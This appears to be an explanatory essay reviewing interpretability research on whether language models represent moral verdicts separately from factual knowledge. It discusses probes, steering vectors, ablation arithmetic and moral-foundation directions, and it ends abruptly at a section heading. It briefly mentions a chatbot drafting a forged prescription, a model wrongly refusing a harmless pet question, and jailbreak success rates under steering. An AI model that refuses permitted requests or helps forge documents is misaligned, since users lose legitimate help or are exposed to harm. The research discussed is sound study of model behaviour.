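# Can moral judgment be separated from general world knowledge inside a language model?

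## What it would mean to separate moral judgment from knowledge

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. In the process it acquires a great deal of knowledge about the world and a tendency to call some conduct right and other conduct wrong. Interpretability research, which studies what happens between a model's input and its output, offers ways to investigate whether moral judgment and knowledge are separate inside the network. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to measure a model's values without also measuring its knowledge, or to change those values without damaging that knowledge.

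*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) begins with an unfinished sentence, "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A model may continue it with "justified" or "wrong". Either answer draws on plain facts: medicine can keep a child alive, a dying child has little time, and stealing means taking what belongs to someone else. It also draws on the facts that most societies condemn theft and that many of their members would excuse this one. *Norm knowledge* is knowledge of what people or cultures approve and condemn, and it is part of the model's knowledge of the world. The *moral verdict* is the model's own answer that the act is right, wrong, acceptable or unacceptable.

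A model's knowledge of a norm and its own moral verdict usually agree, so they are easy to confuse, but they can differ. For example, a model can report correctly that an eighteenth-century officer who declined a duel lost his honour, and also answer that duelling is wrong. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on "moral hypocrisy" in models, a gap between their abstract principles and their judgments of concrete cases.

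Acting on a moral verdict is a separate step from reaching it. A chatbot may say that forging a prescription is wrong and then draft a forged one if the request is worded a certain way. It may also refuse to discuss something it would judge acceptable. Tests of a chatbot's verdicts therefore don't establish how it will act, and a refusal is poor evidence that it judges something wrong.

Even the verdict is hard to define. Liga and colleagues compute it from next-word probabilities by adding up those of 14 approving words ("acceptable", "justified" and so on) and subtracting those of 14 disapproving ones. The score is sensible, but a *base model*, which has had only its first training on text, continues "is morally" by predicting what someone would write next. A sceptic could therefore hold that the score measures only knowledge of norms. "The model's own answer" has a clearer meaning for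 an *instruction-tuned model*, which has had further training to follow instructions and reply as an assistant, but the objection still applies. Only cases in which the norm and the verdict differ, like the duel, can distinguish a verdict from knowledge of the norm.

### Looking inside a model

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the available methods, and most of those that matter here work on one object. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, and after each of its layers, it holds a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. This is the *hidden state*, also known as the residual stream. A layer adds to the vector without overwriting it:

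hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The model computes next-word probabilities from the final hidden state at the last token. *Attention heads* bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the medicine sentence, a head might carry information about "Stealing" to the position of "morally", where the model forms its answer. The feed-forward blocks, which consist of neurons, process each position separately, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen there.

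A *direction* is a vector in the space of hidden states along which some property varies, and several directions together span a *subspace*. Researchers usually find a direction by subtraction. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) averaged the hidden states for 48 sentences about morally good actions, subtracted the average for 48 sentences about bad ones, and used the difference as their morality direction. The projection of a new hidden state onto that direction serves as a measure of how good the described act is. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

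*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) find directions without anyone naming the property beforehand. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The label can be wrong, and researchers can't use the features to study anything the approximation misses.

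A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states. For example, a researcher might collect the hidden states for a thousand acts, label each act right or wrong, train the classifier on them, and test it on acts not used in training.

Probes leave the model unchanged, but other methods intervene while it runs. *Ablation* removes a direction or a component, and what the model then fails to do suggests what the removed part contributed. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state to push behaviour one way. The standard example is a direction for refusal, which researchers build by subtracting the average hidden state for requests the model complies with from the average for requests it refuses. Adding or removing this direction strongly changes how often the model refuses. *Patching* copies a component's activity from one prompt into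 a slightly different one. Liga and colleagues run "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", but replace one attention head's output with its output for the same sentence beginning with "Comforting". If the answer moves towards approval, that head carries something the verdict depends on. Roughly, ablation tests whether a part is necessary for an answer, and patching tests whether it is enough to shift one.

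Researchers also need to measure how such an intervention affects the model's moral verdicts and its knowledge. Many test verdicts with ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios labeled by whether the conduct in them is acceptable. Researchers usually test knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects.

### Four senses of "separate"

The word "separate" covers at least four claims in this research, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

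The weakest claim is that verdicts and facts *can be read separately*, meaning that a probe can recover a verdict from the hidden state without confusing it with a fact. A stronger claim is that *different components compute them*, so that the heads and neurons behind a verdict are not those behind a factual answer. A third claim is that they are *stored in different weights*, the numbers that training fixes and that, unlike hidden states, stay the same from prompt to prompt. The last claim is that they *can be changed separately*, so that someone could alter the model's verdict on theft and leave its knowledge of theft, pharmacies and French law intact. This is the practical claim, since an engineer who can make the change may not care where verdicts and facts are located.

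Some of these claims can be true while others are false. The same attention head can write a moral verdict along one direction and a fact along an orthogonal one, so the two can be read separately even though both depend on that head. A small correction just before the output could also give a model a new verdict, even if all its moral understanding is stored in the same weights as its other knowledge. Barez and colleagues point out that confirming a mechanism through an intervention does not guarantee that anyone can use it to steer the behaviour reliably, partly because networks often have several routes to the same output.

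Two properties are *entangled* when they share directions, components or weights, so that changing one changes the other. Entanglement comes in degrees, and they can be entangled in one of the four senses but not in the others.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have a demanding test for whether two abilities are separate in the brain. They look for a *double dissociation*, in which damage in one place impairs the first ability and spares the second, while damage in another place does the reverse. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca had patients who understood speech but could hardly produce it, and Carl Wernicke had patients who spoke fluently but in a jumble, and had lost their understanding of speech. For a language model, a double dissociation would require one intervention that damages moral verdicts and spares knowledge, and another that damages knowledge and spares moral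 verdicts.

An intervention that impairs moral judgment but spares factual knowledge is not enough to show that the two are separate. Suppose an ablation lowers a model's ETHICS score from 80% to 60% and leaves its MMLU score at 70%. The ablated part might specifically serve moral judgment. Or the model's moral verdicts might have had smaller margins than its factual answers, so that any disturbance of that size would have changed them more. If a second intervention of similar size lowers the MMLU score and leaves the ETHICS score unchanged, the greater fragility of moral verdicts can't explain both results.

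Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, come close to running this test. They gave six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters 46 tasks from the domains of language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item came in two versions with opposite answers. For instance, one version had a lamp shining on rough charcoal, which absorbs the light, and the other had it shining on a steel blade, which reflects it. They estimated a neuron's importance to a task by how much its activity differed between the two versions and how sensitive the answer was to that difference. They then disrupted the top 0.1% of one task's neurons while the model worked on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they did not. For language, the figures were 20.4%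 and less than 0.5%.

Two of the nine social tasks concern norms. One asks whether an act is moral or immoral, the other whether it is socially appropriate. The result is also weakest for social reasoning. Disrupting the neurons of one social task lowered performance by 7.9% on the other social tasks and by 2.0% in the remaining domains, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), and the contrast in the reverse direction was weaker still (p = 0.146). The averages also pool the moral task with questions about emotions, beliefs and who is whose boss. The study therefore makes it plausible that a network with no built-in divisions can develop fairly distinct machinery for different kinds of problem, but it does not establish that moral judgment is one of those kinds. The separation also depends on how many neurons are disrupted. In one of the six models, disrupting the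 top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% raised the damage within a domain to 43.0% and outside it to 16.6%.

A later study of language functions alone has more mixed results. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports two findings that can both be true of the same network: researchers can damage circuits for grammatical fluency and other functions one at a time, and the resulting profiles of impairment are "highly entangled".

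A successful probe falls well short of this standard because it shows only that information is present in the hidden state. As Barez and colleagues explain, the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and check how much of its accuracy remains. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, acknowledges that probes perform well but describes what follows from their success as "less obvious".

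An extra difficulty with morality is that labels for right and wrong acts generally come from people. A probe that predicts these labels may be detecting the model's moral judgment, its knowledge of norms, or just words such as "stole". These coincide on most everyday acts, so even perfect accuracy on those acts would not show which one the probe detects.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes testing whether a model uses the information a probe reads by removing that information from the hidden state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the model was relying on that information or on something removed with it. If it doesn't, the model may still have used the information, since a second copy elsewhere can compensate for the loss. Applying this procedure to moral verdicts, alongside a knowledge test, provides one half of a double dissociation. The other half requires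 a second ablation that targets the knowledge.

### Separate from what?

Any claim that morality is separate, or entangled, needs a second term. Studies use very different ones.

| Morality compared with | Example of a contrast | What entanglement would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | Sizes of animals, temperatures of US states (Cho and colleagues) | Changing the model's verdicts costs it knowledge |
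| Social convention | Greeting or avoiding the host when you arrive at a party (Liga and colleagues) | The model handles the rude and the wrong alike |
| Other evaluation: prudence, taste | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip; trimming or hacking a mansion's hedges (Liga and colleagues) | One general standard of better and worse lies behind many verdicts |
| Other evaluation: grammar, price | "I go to the store" or "I goes to the store"; a Fabergé egg or a plastic one (Cho and colleagues) | Moral goodness leaks into judgments that have nothing to do with it |

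A finding from one row of the table does not carry over to another. If a model gives a grammatical sentence a lower grammar rating because it describes cruelty, the model's moral and grammatical evaluations are entangled. We would still know little about whether its judgment of cruelty is entangled with its knowledge of facts such as the boiling point of water. Someone who wants to edit a model's values without harming its knowledge needs evidence from the first row, and results from the lower rows can be mistaken for that evidence.

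Comparing moral sentences with plain facts is tricky because they differ in more than morality. A sentence about theft involves people, an action and a bad outcome, while a sentence about the size of a bear has none of these. The hardest difference to exclude is *valence*, how good or bad a thing is in general. A flat tyre, for example, is bad even though nobody has done wrong. A component that responds to theft but not to bears could be responding to anything bad, and only a comparison with something like the flat tyre would reveal this. So a study needs neutral facts to test for damage to knowledge, and good and bad things unrelated to morality to test whether the component responds specifically to morality.

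### The arithmetic of ablation

How much knowledge would the removal of a moral direction destroy? For a single direction the geometry gives an exact answer. Let m be a direction for moral verdicts and f a direction for some fact, each of length one, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors of length one this is just their dot product. Ablating m turns a hidden state h into

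h − (h·m) m

Applying the ablation to f instead of h gives f − cm, whose squared length is 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c². The ablation therefore removes a fraction c² of f's squared length.

The loss is the square of the cosine, so it is only 1% at c = 0.1 but 56% at c = 0.75. Two directions picked at random in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, which gives a loss of 0.02%. Directions in a network are not random, though, and networks appear to represent more properties than they have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and some overlap is unavoidable.

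*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports on six probes, one for each category of Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The average cosine between pairs of the resulting directions was 0.26. If the directions for care and loyalty had that cosine, removing the care direction would remove about 7% of the loyalty direction's squared length. This average only compares moral directions with each other. It doesn't measure how close they lie to directions for factual knowledge, which someone editing the model would most want to know.

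The effect on a fact depends on the intervention. Removing several mutually perpendicular directions adds up their shares, so removing ten at c = 0.1 takes away 10% of a fact. Cho and colleagues found that ordinary ablation gave unreliable results in their validation tests and used a doubled version, which subtracts 2(h·m)m and so reverses the moral component. The length of f then stays the same, but its projection onto its original direction drops from 1 to 1 − 2c². That is 0.98 at c = 0.1 and −0.125 at c = 0.75, which would slightly reverse the fact.

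The cosine is also easy to confuse with a correlation. Researchers often project many sentences onto two directions and report the correlation between the two sets of readings, which depends on the sentences as well as on the angle between the directions. If every good deed in the sample is described in good grammar, the readings for morality and grammar will correlate even when the directions are at right angles and removing one would leave the other intact. Cho and colleagues guarded against this by writing sentences in which moral and grammatical quality vary independently, so their correlations do reflect something about the models. But these correlations are still not values of c, so squaring them is not a sound way to predict the damage from an ablation.

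The share of squared length lost measures only what is removed from the hidden state at one point. Finding out how that loss affects the model's answers requires an experiment, because the model may answer correctly from half of a signal or recover the rest from another layer.

### The same question about people

Moral psychologists have argued for decades about whether moral judgment is separate from other kinds of judgment in humans. Elliot Turiel held that it is a domain of its own. Developmental research in his tradition, as Liga and colleagues summarise it, found that moral transgressions differ from conventional ones in how serious they seem, how generally they apply and whether they depend on authority. Hitting another child is still wrong if the teacher permits it, but talking out of turn is not. Jonathan Haidt, who stressed intuition, and Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, who studied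 the psychology of norms, treated moral judgment as one use of a broader capacity for evaluating conduct by norms of all kinds. This dispute is about whether morality is distinct from other norms, and it has almost no bearing on whether morality is distinct from factual knowledge. Studies of language models that base their design on it tend to leave that second question out too.

### Four views

There are four competing views of how moral judgment relates to knowledge in a language model. The first is that the model represents moral content separately, in directions or features that respond more to matters such as harm, cheating or betrayal than to anything else. The second is that the model uses a single mechanism to evaluate morality and every other norm, which is how Liga and colleagues interpret the attention heads they located in 14 models. The third is that moral understanding is ordinary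 knowledge, stored with the rest of the model's knowledge, and only the decision based on it is separate. The fourth and most sceptical view is that no unique line divides a model's beliefs from its values, because different ways of drawing the line can explain the same behaviour equally well.

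## The view that moral content has its own place in the model

The idea that moral content has a separate place inside a language model began with work by Schramowski and colleagues (2022, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) on models such as BERT, which are older and smaller than today's chatbots. They took the vectors that a model assigns to short phrases describing actions and looked for the direction along which these vectors varied most. A phrase's position along this "moral direction" matched people's views of how acceptable the action was, although nobody had trained the model to rate actions.

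The result may only reflect the text the model learned from. That text is full of approval and disapproval, so a model that predicts it well should pick up on them whether or not it has moral opinions. We also can't tell from a single line from good to bad whether morality has its own place in the model or shares one with everything else that is good or bad. Later researchers therefore looked for more structure. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites work by Karami and colleagues (2025), who could read several kinds of moral concern from the middle layers of large models.

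If this view is right, the model should represent cruelty, cheating and betrayal differently from one another and from mere rudeness. Pushing the hidden state along the direction that represents one of these wrongs should also change the model's moral answers and leave most other answers unchanged. Three studies from 2026 provide the best evidence for these predictions.

### Moral Foundations Theory

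All three studies rely on Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. It holds that people have several distinct moral sensitivities, each linked to a different problem in human evolution. The standard list pairs each with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation. Liberty and oppression was added later. For example, laughing at a classmate who forgets her lines in a play violates care, and defiling a temple violates sanctity. The theory also predicts two clusters: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into groups.

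Psychologists dispute parts of this. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that all moral judgments are based on perceived harm. The human evidence summarised in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* partly supports both views, since the foundations show up as distinct but correlated, and the two clusters do not appear in every culture.

The theory classifies moral concerns but doesn't specify what is right. Two people may agree that a soldier's desertion is a matter of loyalty but disagree about whether it was wrong. Similarly, a direction for loyalty in a model could mark that a sentence is about loyalty without indicating whether the conduct it describes is right or wrong.

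### Fourteen models and a control for convention

The largest of the three studies, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, is by computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California. They examined seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They used a language model to write about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five moral foundations, based on a published set of vignettes, and experts reviewed the results. They did the same for breaches of social convention. At each layer, they then found a direction for each foundation by subtraction, using the convention scenarios as the baseline.

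Convention is a good control. Both sets of scenarios describe somebody breaking a norm, in sentences of similar form and length, so the subtraction cancels what they have in common. The care direction therefore can't simply be a detector of misconduct. But the subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, not only the moral one. Cruelty is more serious than bad manners and more upsetting to read about, and it involves different subject matter, such as injuries and tears.

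The team checked whether the moral scenarios were more negative in tone, using a program that scores the emotional charge of words. They found no consistent difference, and the loyalty scenarios scored as more positive than the convention ones. Since the loyalty scenarios describe betrayals, this mostly shows that the program scores vocabulary rather than the events described. The control also doesn't cover plain facts, because neither set contains any.

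To test whether the directions work on natural text, the team applied them to Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In all seven base models and for all five foundations, the labeled posts scored higher on average than the comparison posts, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. When one labeled post and one comparison post are drawn at random, the labeled post would score higher 50% of the time by chance. The median across the base models was 61% for authority, the best-separated foundation, and 56% for loyalty, the worst. The best model averaged 66%.

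These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best, so they somewhat overstate how well the directions work. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the labeled posts even scored lower than the comparison posts at a third of the layers. The paper also describes the comparison posts as "social norm" in some places and "non-moral" in others, which matters because moral talk is easier to tell from ordinary chat than from talk about manners. Still, the directions came from tidy one-sentence scenarios, so it is a real success that they carry over to Reddit posts at all.

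The directions are already present in the base models. Instruction tuning strengthens some and weakens others, depending on the developer. It raised the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and lowered the separation for every foundation in Qwen2.5-7B. The team takes the directions' presence in base models as evidence that moral structure arises from learning to predict text. But base models don't yet have a consistent point of view from which to give verdicts, so the finding fits knowledge of norms at least as well.

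To look more closely at what the directions contain, the team picked out the ten SAE features closest to each foundation's direction, at every fourth layer in four of the models. GPT-5.1 described the web texts that activated each feature most, and people then checked the descriptions. One care feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to graphic accounts of suffering, such as a text about maggots eating rabbits alive. Another responds to atrocities such as the Holocaust. The authority features include one for company hierarchies and one for job titles containing the word "assistant". A sanctity feature has a sample text about drug metabolism.

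The team reads these features as the fine-grained parts of moral concepts, but many of them look more like ordinary subjects that moral discussions tend to involve. The example about rabbits, for instance, involves no wrongdoing. The labels are also somewhat doubtful, since the paper's discussion describes one feature as responding to emotional distress, while its list of features labels the same one as organisational management.

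### What the steering moved, and what it left alone

The team then steered the models while they answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks for ratings from 1 to 5. They added a foundation's direction to the hidden state or subtracted it, in amounts up to 20% of the hidden state's usual length. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, they found a layer at which the score for that foundation rose or fell almost exactly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted.

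The size of the effect varied widely across models and moral foundations. By the slopes the team reports, the largest push raised the score by about 0.28 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.52 in Mistral-7B-Instruct, but by only 0.08 and 0.03 in their base versions. In the Qwen models, by contrast, instruction tuning made steering two to four times weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a push along the authority direction had less than a fifth of the effect of the same push along the care direction. Steering with the ten closest SAE features instead of the full direction had a larger effect in 17 of 20 cases.

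Steering along the difference between care and authority also shifted the models' answers on a separate survey of personal values. The shift matched the prediction of moral psychology in 76% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

The MMLU test is the most relevant result on whether moral judgment can be separated from knowledge. The team ran 2,000 MMLU questions on 11 of the models under the same steering. Within the range used for the questionnaire, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points, and nine lost less than one point. At double the steering strength, the worst-affected model lost 5.2 points. Steering by SAE features lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score more, by about 3.4 points even within the normal range.

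This is good evidence that a small moral push does little general damage, but it is weaker evidence of separation than it looks. One of the 11 models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 26% on MMLU before any steering, and guessing earns 25%, so its score could hardly fall. The questionnaire is also more sensitive than MMLU. The team computed questionnaire scores from the probabilities of all five ratings, so even a slight shift changes them. An MMLU score changes only when a push is large enough to make a different answer the most likely one. A push could therefore disturb moral and factual answers equally and still show up mainly in the questionnaire. A fairer comparison would also track the probability of the correct MMLU answer.

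### Six probes and what they share

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson used probes to find directions in three base models from the OLMo family, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. For each of the six foundations, including liberty, a probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones matched for topic, length and structure. All six probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer, though each was tested on only 16 sentences.

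The average cosine between the six directions is 0.26, so they are mostly distinct but have something in common. The cosines would be close to 1 if the model had a single detector for moral content, and close to 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated.

To test whether any six probes would overlap this much, Reblitz-Richardson built six more in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, about a twentieth of the moral figure. This low figure depended on matching the sentences. When the six non-moral concepts were all contrasted with one common pool of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, because every direction then contained the same difference from that pool.

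The comparison shows that the moral directions are related, but it provides less evidence about why. Care and fairness are branches of one subject, unlike tense and formality, which have no reason to overlap. Directions for six branches of another subject, such as six kinds of illness or sport, might overlap just as much. Emotional charge could also explain the overlap, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are both upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study does not control for this, and claims only that the common part is specific to morality relative to the six concepts tested.

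The theory's two clusters, {care, fairness, liberty} and {loyalty, authority, sanctity}, did not appear, as the cosines within them were no higher than chance would produce. But the test is weak, because six items can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would give p = 0.10. In the smallest model, the p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and the predicted split ranked no higher than fourth of the ten at any layer.

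The 14-model study also found no such clusters, but the foundations were arranged differently. Care and sanctity were separate from each other and from the other foundations, and loyalty and authority were close together in every model. In the smallest OLMo model, however, care and sanctity were in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. These differences make it hard to treat any one arrangement as the way language models organise morality.

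A further check raises doubts about the individual directions. Reblitz-Richardson estimated them a second time from 30 published vignettes, five per foundation, in a 7-billion-parameter model. The two directions for the same foundation had cosines between 0.07 and 0.21. Within the original materials, directions for *different* foundations had an average cosine of about 0.41 by the same method. So a care direction was more similar to a loyalty direction from the same set of sentences than to a care direction from another set. Estimates from five vignettes are noisy, which must account for part of the gap. But to support the claim that a model has a single care direction, different sets of sentences should yield similar estimates of it.

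### Dilemmas

The same study includes 300 dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, which pits care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each of the 15 pairs, a probe learned to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences.

If the model builds its representation of a dilemma from the two moral foundations in conflict, the dilemma's direction should lie partly in the plane spanned by their directions. Only a small part of it does, averaging 11.8% of its squared length at the best layer, compared with 4.4% for planes spanned by two foundations not involved in the dilemma. A random direction would have about 0.1% of its squared length in the plane. The two foundations in conflict contribute almost equally.

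Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the conflict rather than a resolved judgment, and suggests that moral comprehension may be separable from moral judgment. The first half of the result supports the view that foundations are working parts of a larger representation. The conclusion about judgment doesn't follow, because the probes learned to recognise dilemmas and none was trained to predict which side the model would take. The model could have a direction for the verdict that these probes wouldn't detect. The remaining 88% of each dilemma's direction is also hard to interpret, because the dilemmas are little stories while the single-foundation sentences are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson attributes much of the difference to style.

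### From vice to virtue

The directions discussed so far mark which foundation a text concerns. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that distinguish good conduct from bad, which is closer to a moral judgment. They had a language model write pairs of sentences with the same beginning and opposite endings. In one pair, the narrator is at an animal shelter and either volunteers to help or ignores the animals' needs. For each foundation, they subtracted the average hidden state for the bad endings from the average for the good ones to get a "moral vector".

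They added these vectors to a Llama-3.1 model while it continued neutral openings, then had GPT-5 classify each continuation as virtuous, vicious or neutral. The share of virtuous continuations changed as follows.

| Foundation | Strong push towards vice | No steering | Strong push towards virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 65% | 92% |
| Sanctity | 17% | 65% | 90% |
| Authority | 17% | 55% | 87% |
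| Fairness | 14% | 36% | 76% |
| Loyalty | 17% | 58% | 61% |

These effects are large, but the paper's statement that virtuous continuations passed 85% across foundations holds for only three of the five. For loyalty, the share of virtuous continuations peaked at 69% with a push half as strong, then fell as the push increased.

Hu and colleagues also built a system that uses a probe to detect signs of vice in a request and adds the matching vectors only when the probe's confidence passes a threshold. With this system, attempts to extract harmful content succeeded 19.66% of the time and the model wrongly refused 2% of harmless requests, both improvements on the unmodified model. This combination is the best argument for the vectors' usefulness, because a crude push towards refusal would have blocked more attacks but also caused more wrong refusals. The modified model helped a user who asked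 where to have a sick dog put down, a request the original had refused, and it declined to promote a cleaning product made of bleach and vinegar.

It is less clear that the five vectors represent five different moral concerns. When Hu and colleagues injected the vectors into the model and had it describe them, it described both the fairness and authority vectors as "Justice", and the sanctity vector as doing good and avoiding harm. All five vectors also made the probe less likely to detect degradation.

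The continuations suggest that the direction partly captures mood. Given an opening about visiting a historic temple, the model wrote of disgust at the stench when pushed towards vice and of a serene atmosphere when pushed towards virtue. The visitor does nothing right or wrong in either continuation, and a direction for pleasantness would produce much the same pair of sentences.

### How much steering can prove

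A steering result shows that a direction is sufficient to move an answer. It does not show that the direction is dedicated to morality, and simple algebra explains why. Suppose the model's leaning towards a moral answer depends on the hidden state h through some direction w, so that the leaning is w·h. Adding λ times a steering direction v changes it by

λ (w·v)

Steering along any v that isn't perpendicular to w will therefore change the answer, in proportion to how strongly v is applied. If both vectors have length one and their cosine is 0.3, steering along v has 30% of the effect of steering equally strongly along w. A direction for unpleasantness or physical injury could easily overlap with w that much.

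Most smooth responses are roughly linear over a short enough range, even in a nonlinear network. Almost any direction with a measurable effect would therefore be expected to produce the proportional response that counted as a success, which makes the 68 successes out of 70 somewhat less impressive. The response also had to go the right way at only one of the dozens of layers in each model. Running the same procedure with random directions would show how often success comes by chance. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* does not include that comparison for its steering results, and Reblitz-Richardson describes similar checks on an OLMo model as preliminary because they lack it too.

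Steering vectors can also be unreliable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested them on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. A vector that worked on average could have no effect on some questions and push the answer the wrong way on others. Steering worked best when the pairs of examples all differed in roughly the same direction and the hidden states for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along that direction. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly describes how the model represents the behaviour.

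An average score on a moral questionnaire can rise while the answers to some of its questions move the other way, so the average is a poor measure of how consistently a vector works. Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions yet worked about equally well. If this holds for morality too, success with one vector doesn't identify where the model represents care or loyalty, because other vectors might have worked as well. Braun's questions were not about moral foundations, so for now the comparison with the moral studies is an analogy.

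To show that a direction is also necessary, researchers have to ablate it.

### Partial separation

Defenders of the view can answer that they never claimed moral content was completely separate. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* describes moral concepts as "distributed, layered, and partly disentangled", and compares them with findings from brain imaging, where different moral concerns activate overlapping regions but still produce distinguishable patterns. An average cosine of 0.26 also indicates partial overlap. On this account, we should expect features to mix concepts and steering to have side effects, and a direction can still be useful if it captures more than one concept.

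The reply is fair, and it fits the evidence better than the same paper's bolder phrase, "irreducible geometric dimensions", which doesn't suit loyalty and authority because they are too close together in all 14 models. But the value of a claim of partial separation depends on how separate the moral content is, and from what. None of the three studies measured the angle between a moral direction and a direction for factual knowledge. The only evidence on that comparison is the MMLU check, with its unequal measurements.

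The modest claim is also easier for a rival account to explain. Suppose a model had one mechanism for judging conduct against norms of every kind, along with ordinary knowledge of whether a sentence concerns an injury, a superior or a temple. Each direction built by contrasting moral scenarios with other sentences would then combine a shared evaluative part with a part specific to its subject. The directions would be distinct but overlap somewhat, and steering along them would change the model's moral answers.

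## The view that one evaluative mechanism serves morality and every other norm

The best case for a single evaluative mechanism comes from Liga and colleagues, who tested whether 14 models use the same components to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. If they do, a component that seems specific to morality in a study of moral sentences will also be used to judge manners and prudence.

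An attention head could affect how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" because the sentence describes a moral matter, because it calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, or because it contains the word "morally". Heads that respond to moral content should affect the answer more when the sentence is about mocking a crying child than when it is about avoiding the host at a party. Heads that respond to norms of any kind should affect both answers equally. Heads that respond to the word "morally" should affect the answer whatever the sentence describes, but only if the word is present.

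### Finding the heads

Liga and colleagues started with 73 pairs of moral sentences and 32 control pairs. One moral pair contrasts lying to save innocent lives with lying to save face, and one control pair contrasts summer and winter weather in Paris. The researchers patched one head at a time, copying its output from the better sentence of a pair into the worse one, and measured the head's effect on that pair by how far the answer moved.

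Looking for heads with larger effects on moral pairs than on controls does not isolate heads specific to morality. In the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had larger effects on the moral pairs, 2.25 times as large on average. In a pilot, the team compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", and the average ratio fell to 1.03. The excess therefore came from something peculiar to the original controls, which had different endings and answer words and didn't describe anyone's conduct.

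To remove this distortion, the team divided each head's effect on a pair by the total for all heads on the same pair:

share of a head = size of its effect ÷ sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

Suppose copying one head moves the answer by 0.06 on a pair about theft and by 0.03 on a pair about rudeness, and the effects of all heads add up to 1.2 for theft and 0.6 for rudeness. The head's raw effect is twice as large for theft, but its share of the total is 5% in both cases. In Qwen2.5-3B, the head that looked most moral had a raw effect 87 times as large on moral pairs as on controls, but its share was only 3.8 times as large.

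For the main test, the team kept the ten heads in each model whose raw effects differed most between moral and control pairs. Because this search used moral pairs, it should favour heads that specialise in morality, if there are any.

### The 227 pairs

The main test used new pairs of short phrases. Each pair has a better and a worse version that differ in one to three tokens but have the same token count, so a head's output can be copied position by position. The moral pairs concern harm, honesty, consent and similar matters. The pairs about other norms concern prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of reasoning, as in "verifying" or "trusting" a surprising statistic before citing it. The descriptive pairs, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought, don't involve anyone's conduct.

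Five people who did not know which group each pair belonged to said which version was better and whether it involved a judgment of anyone's conduct. They also rated, from 0 to 3, how much the difference between the versions was a matter of morality and of each of the other standards. The team kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed with its intended better version and its intended group. Of the 242 pairs rated, 227 passed: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. The average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for those about other norms, so the comparison is between moral and non-moral norms, at least as ordinary readers see them.

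Each phrase appeared after two example sentences, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad. The prompt then ended in either "is morally" or just "is". The examples make the model more likely to continue with an evaluation even without the word "morally". For each version, the team calculated the approval score described in the first section. The gap between the two scores measures the model's preference for the better version.

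### Equal shares for moral and other norms

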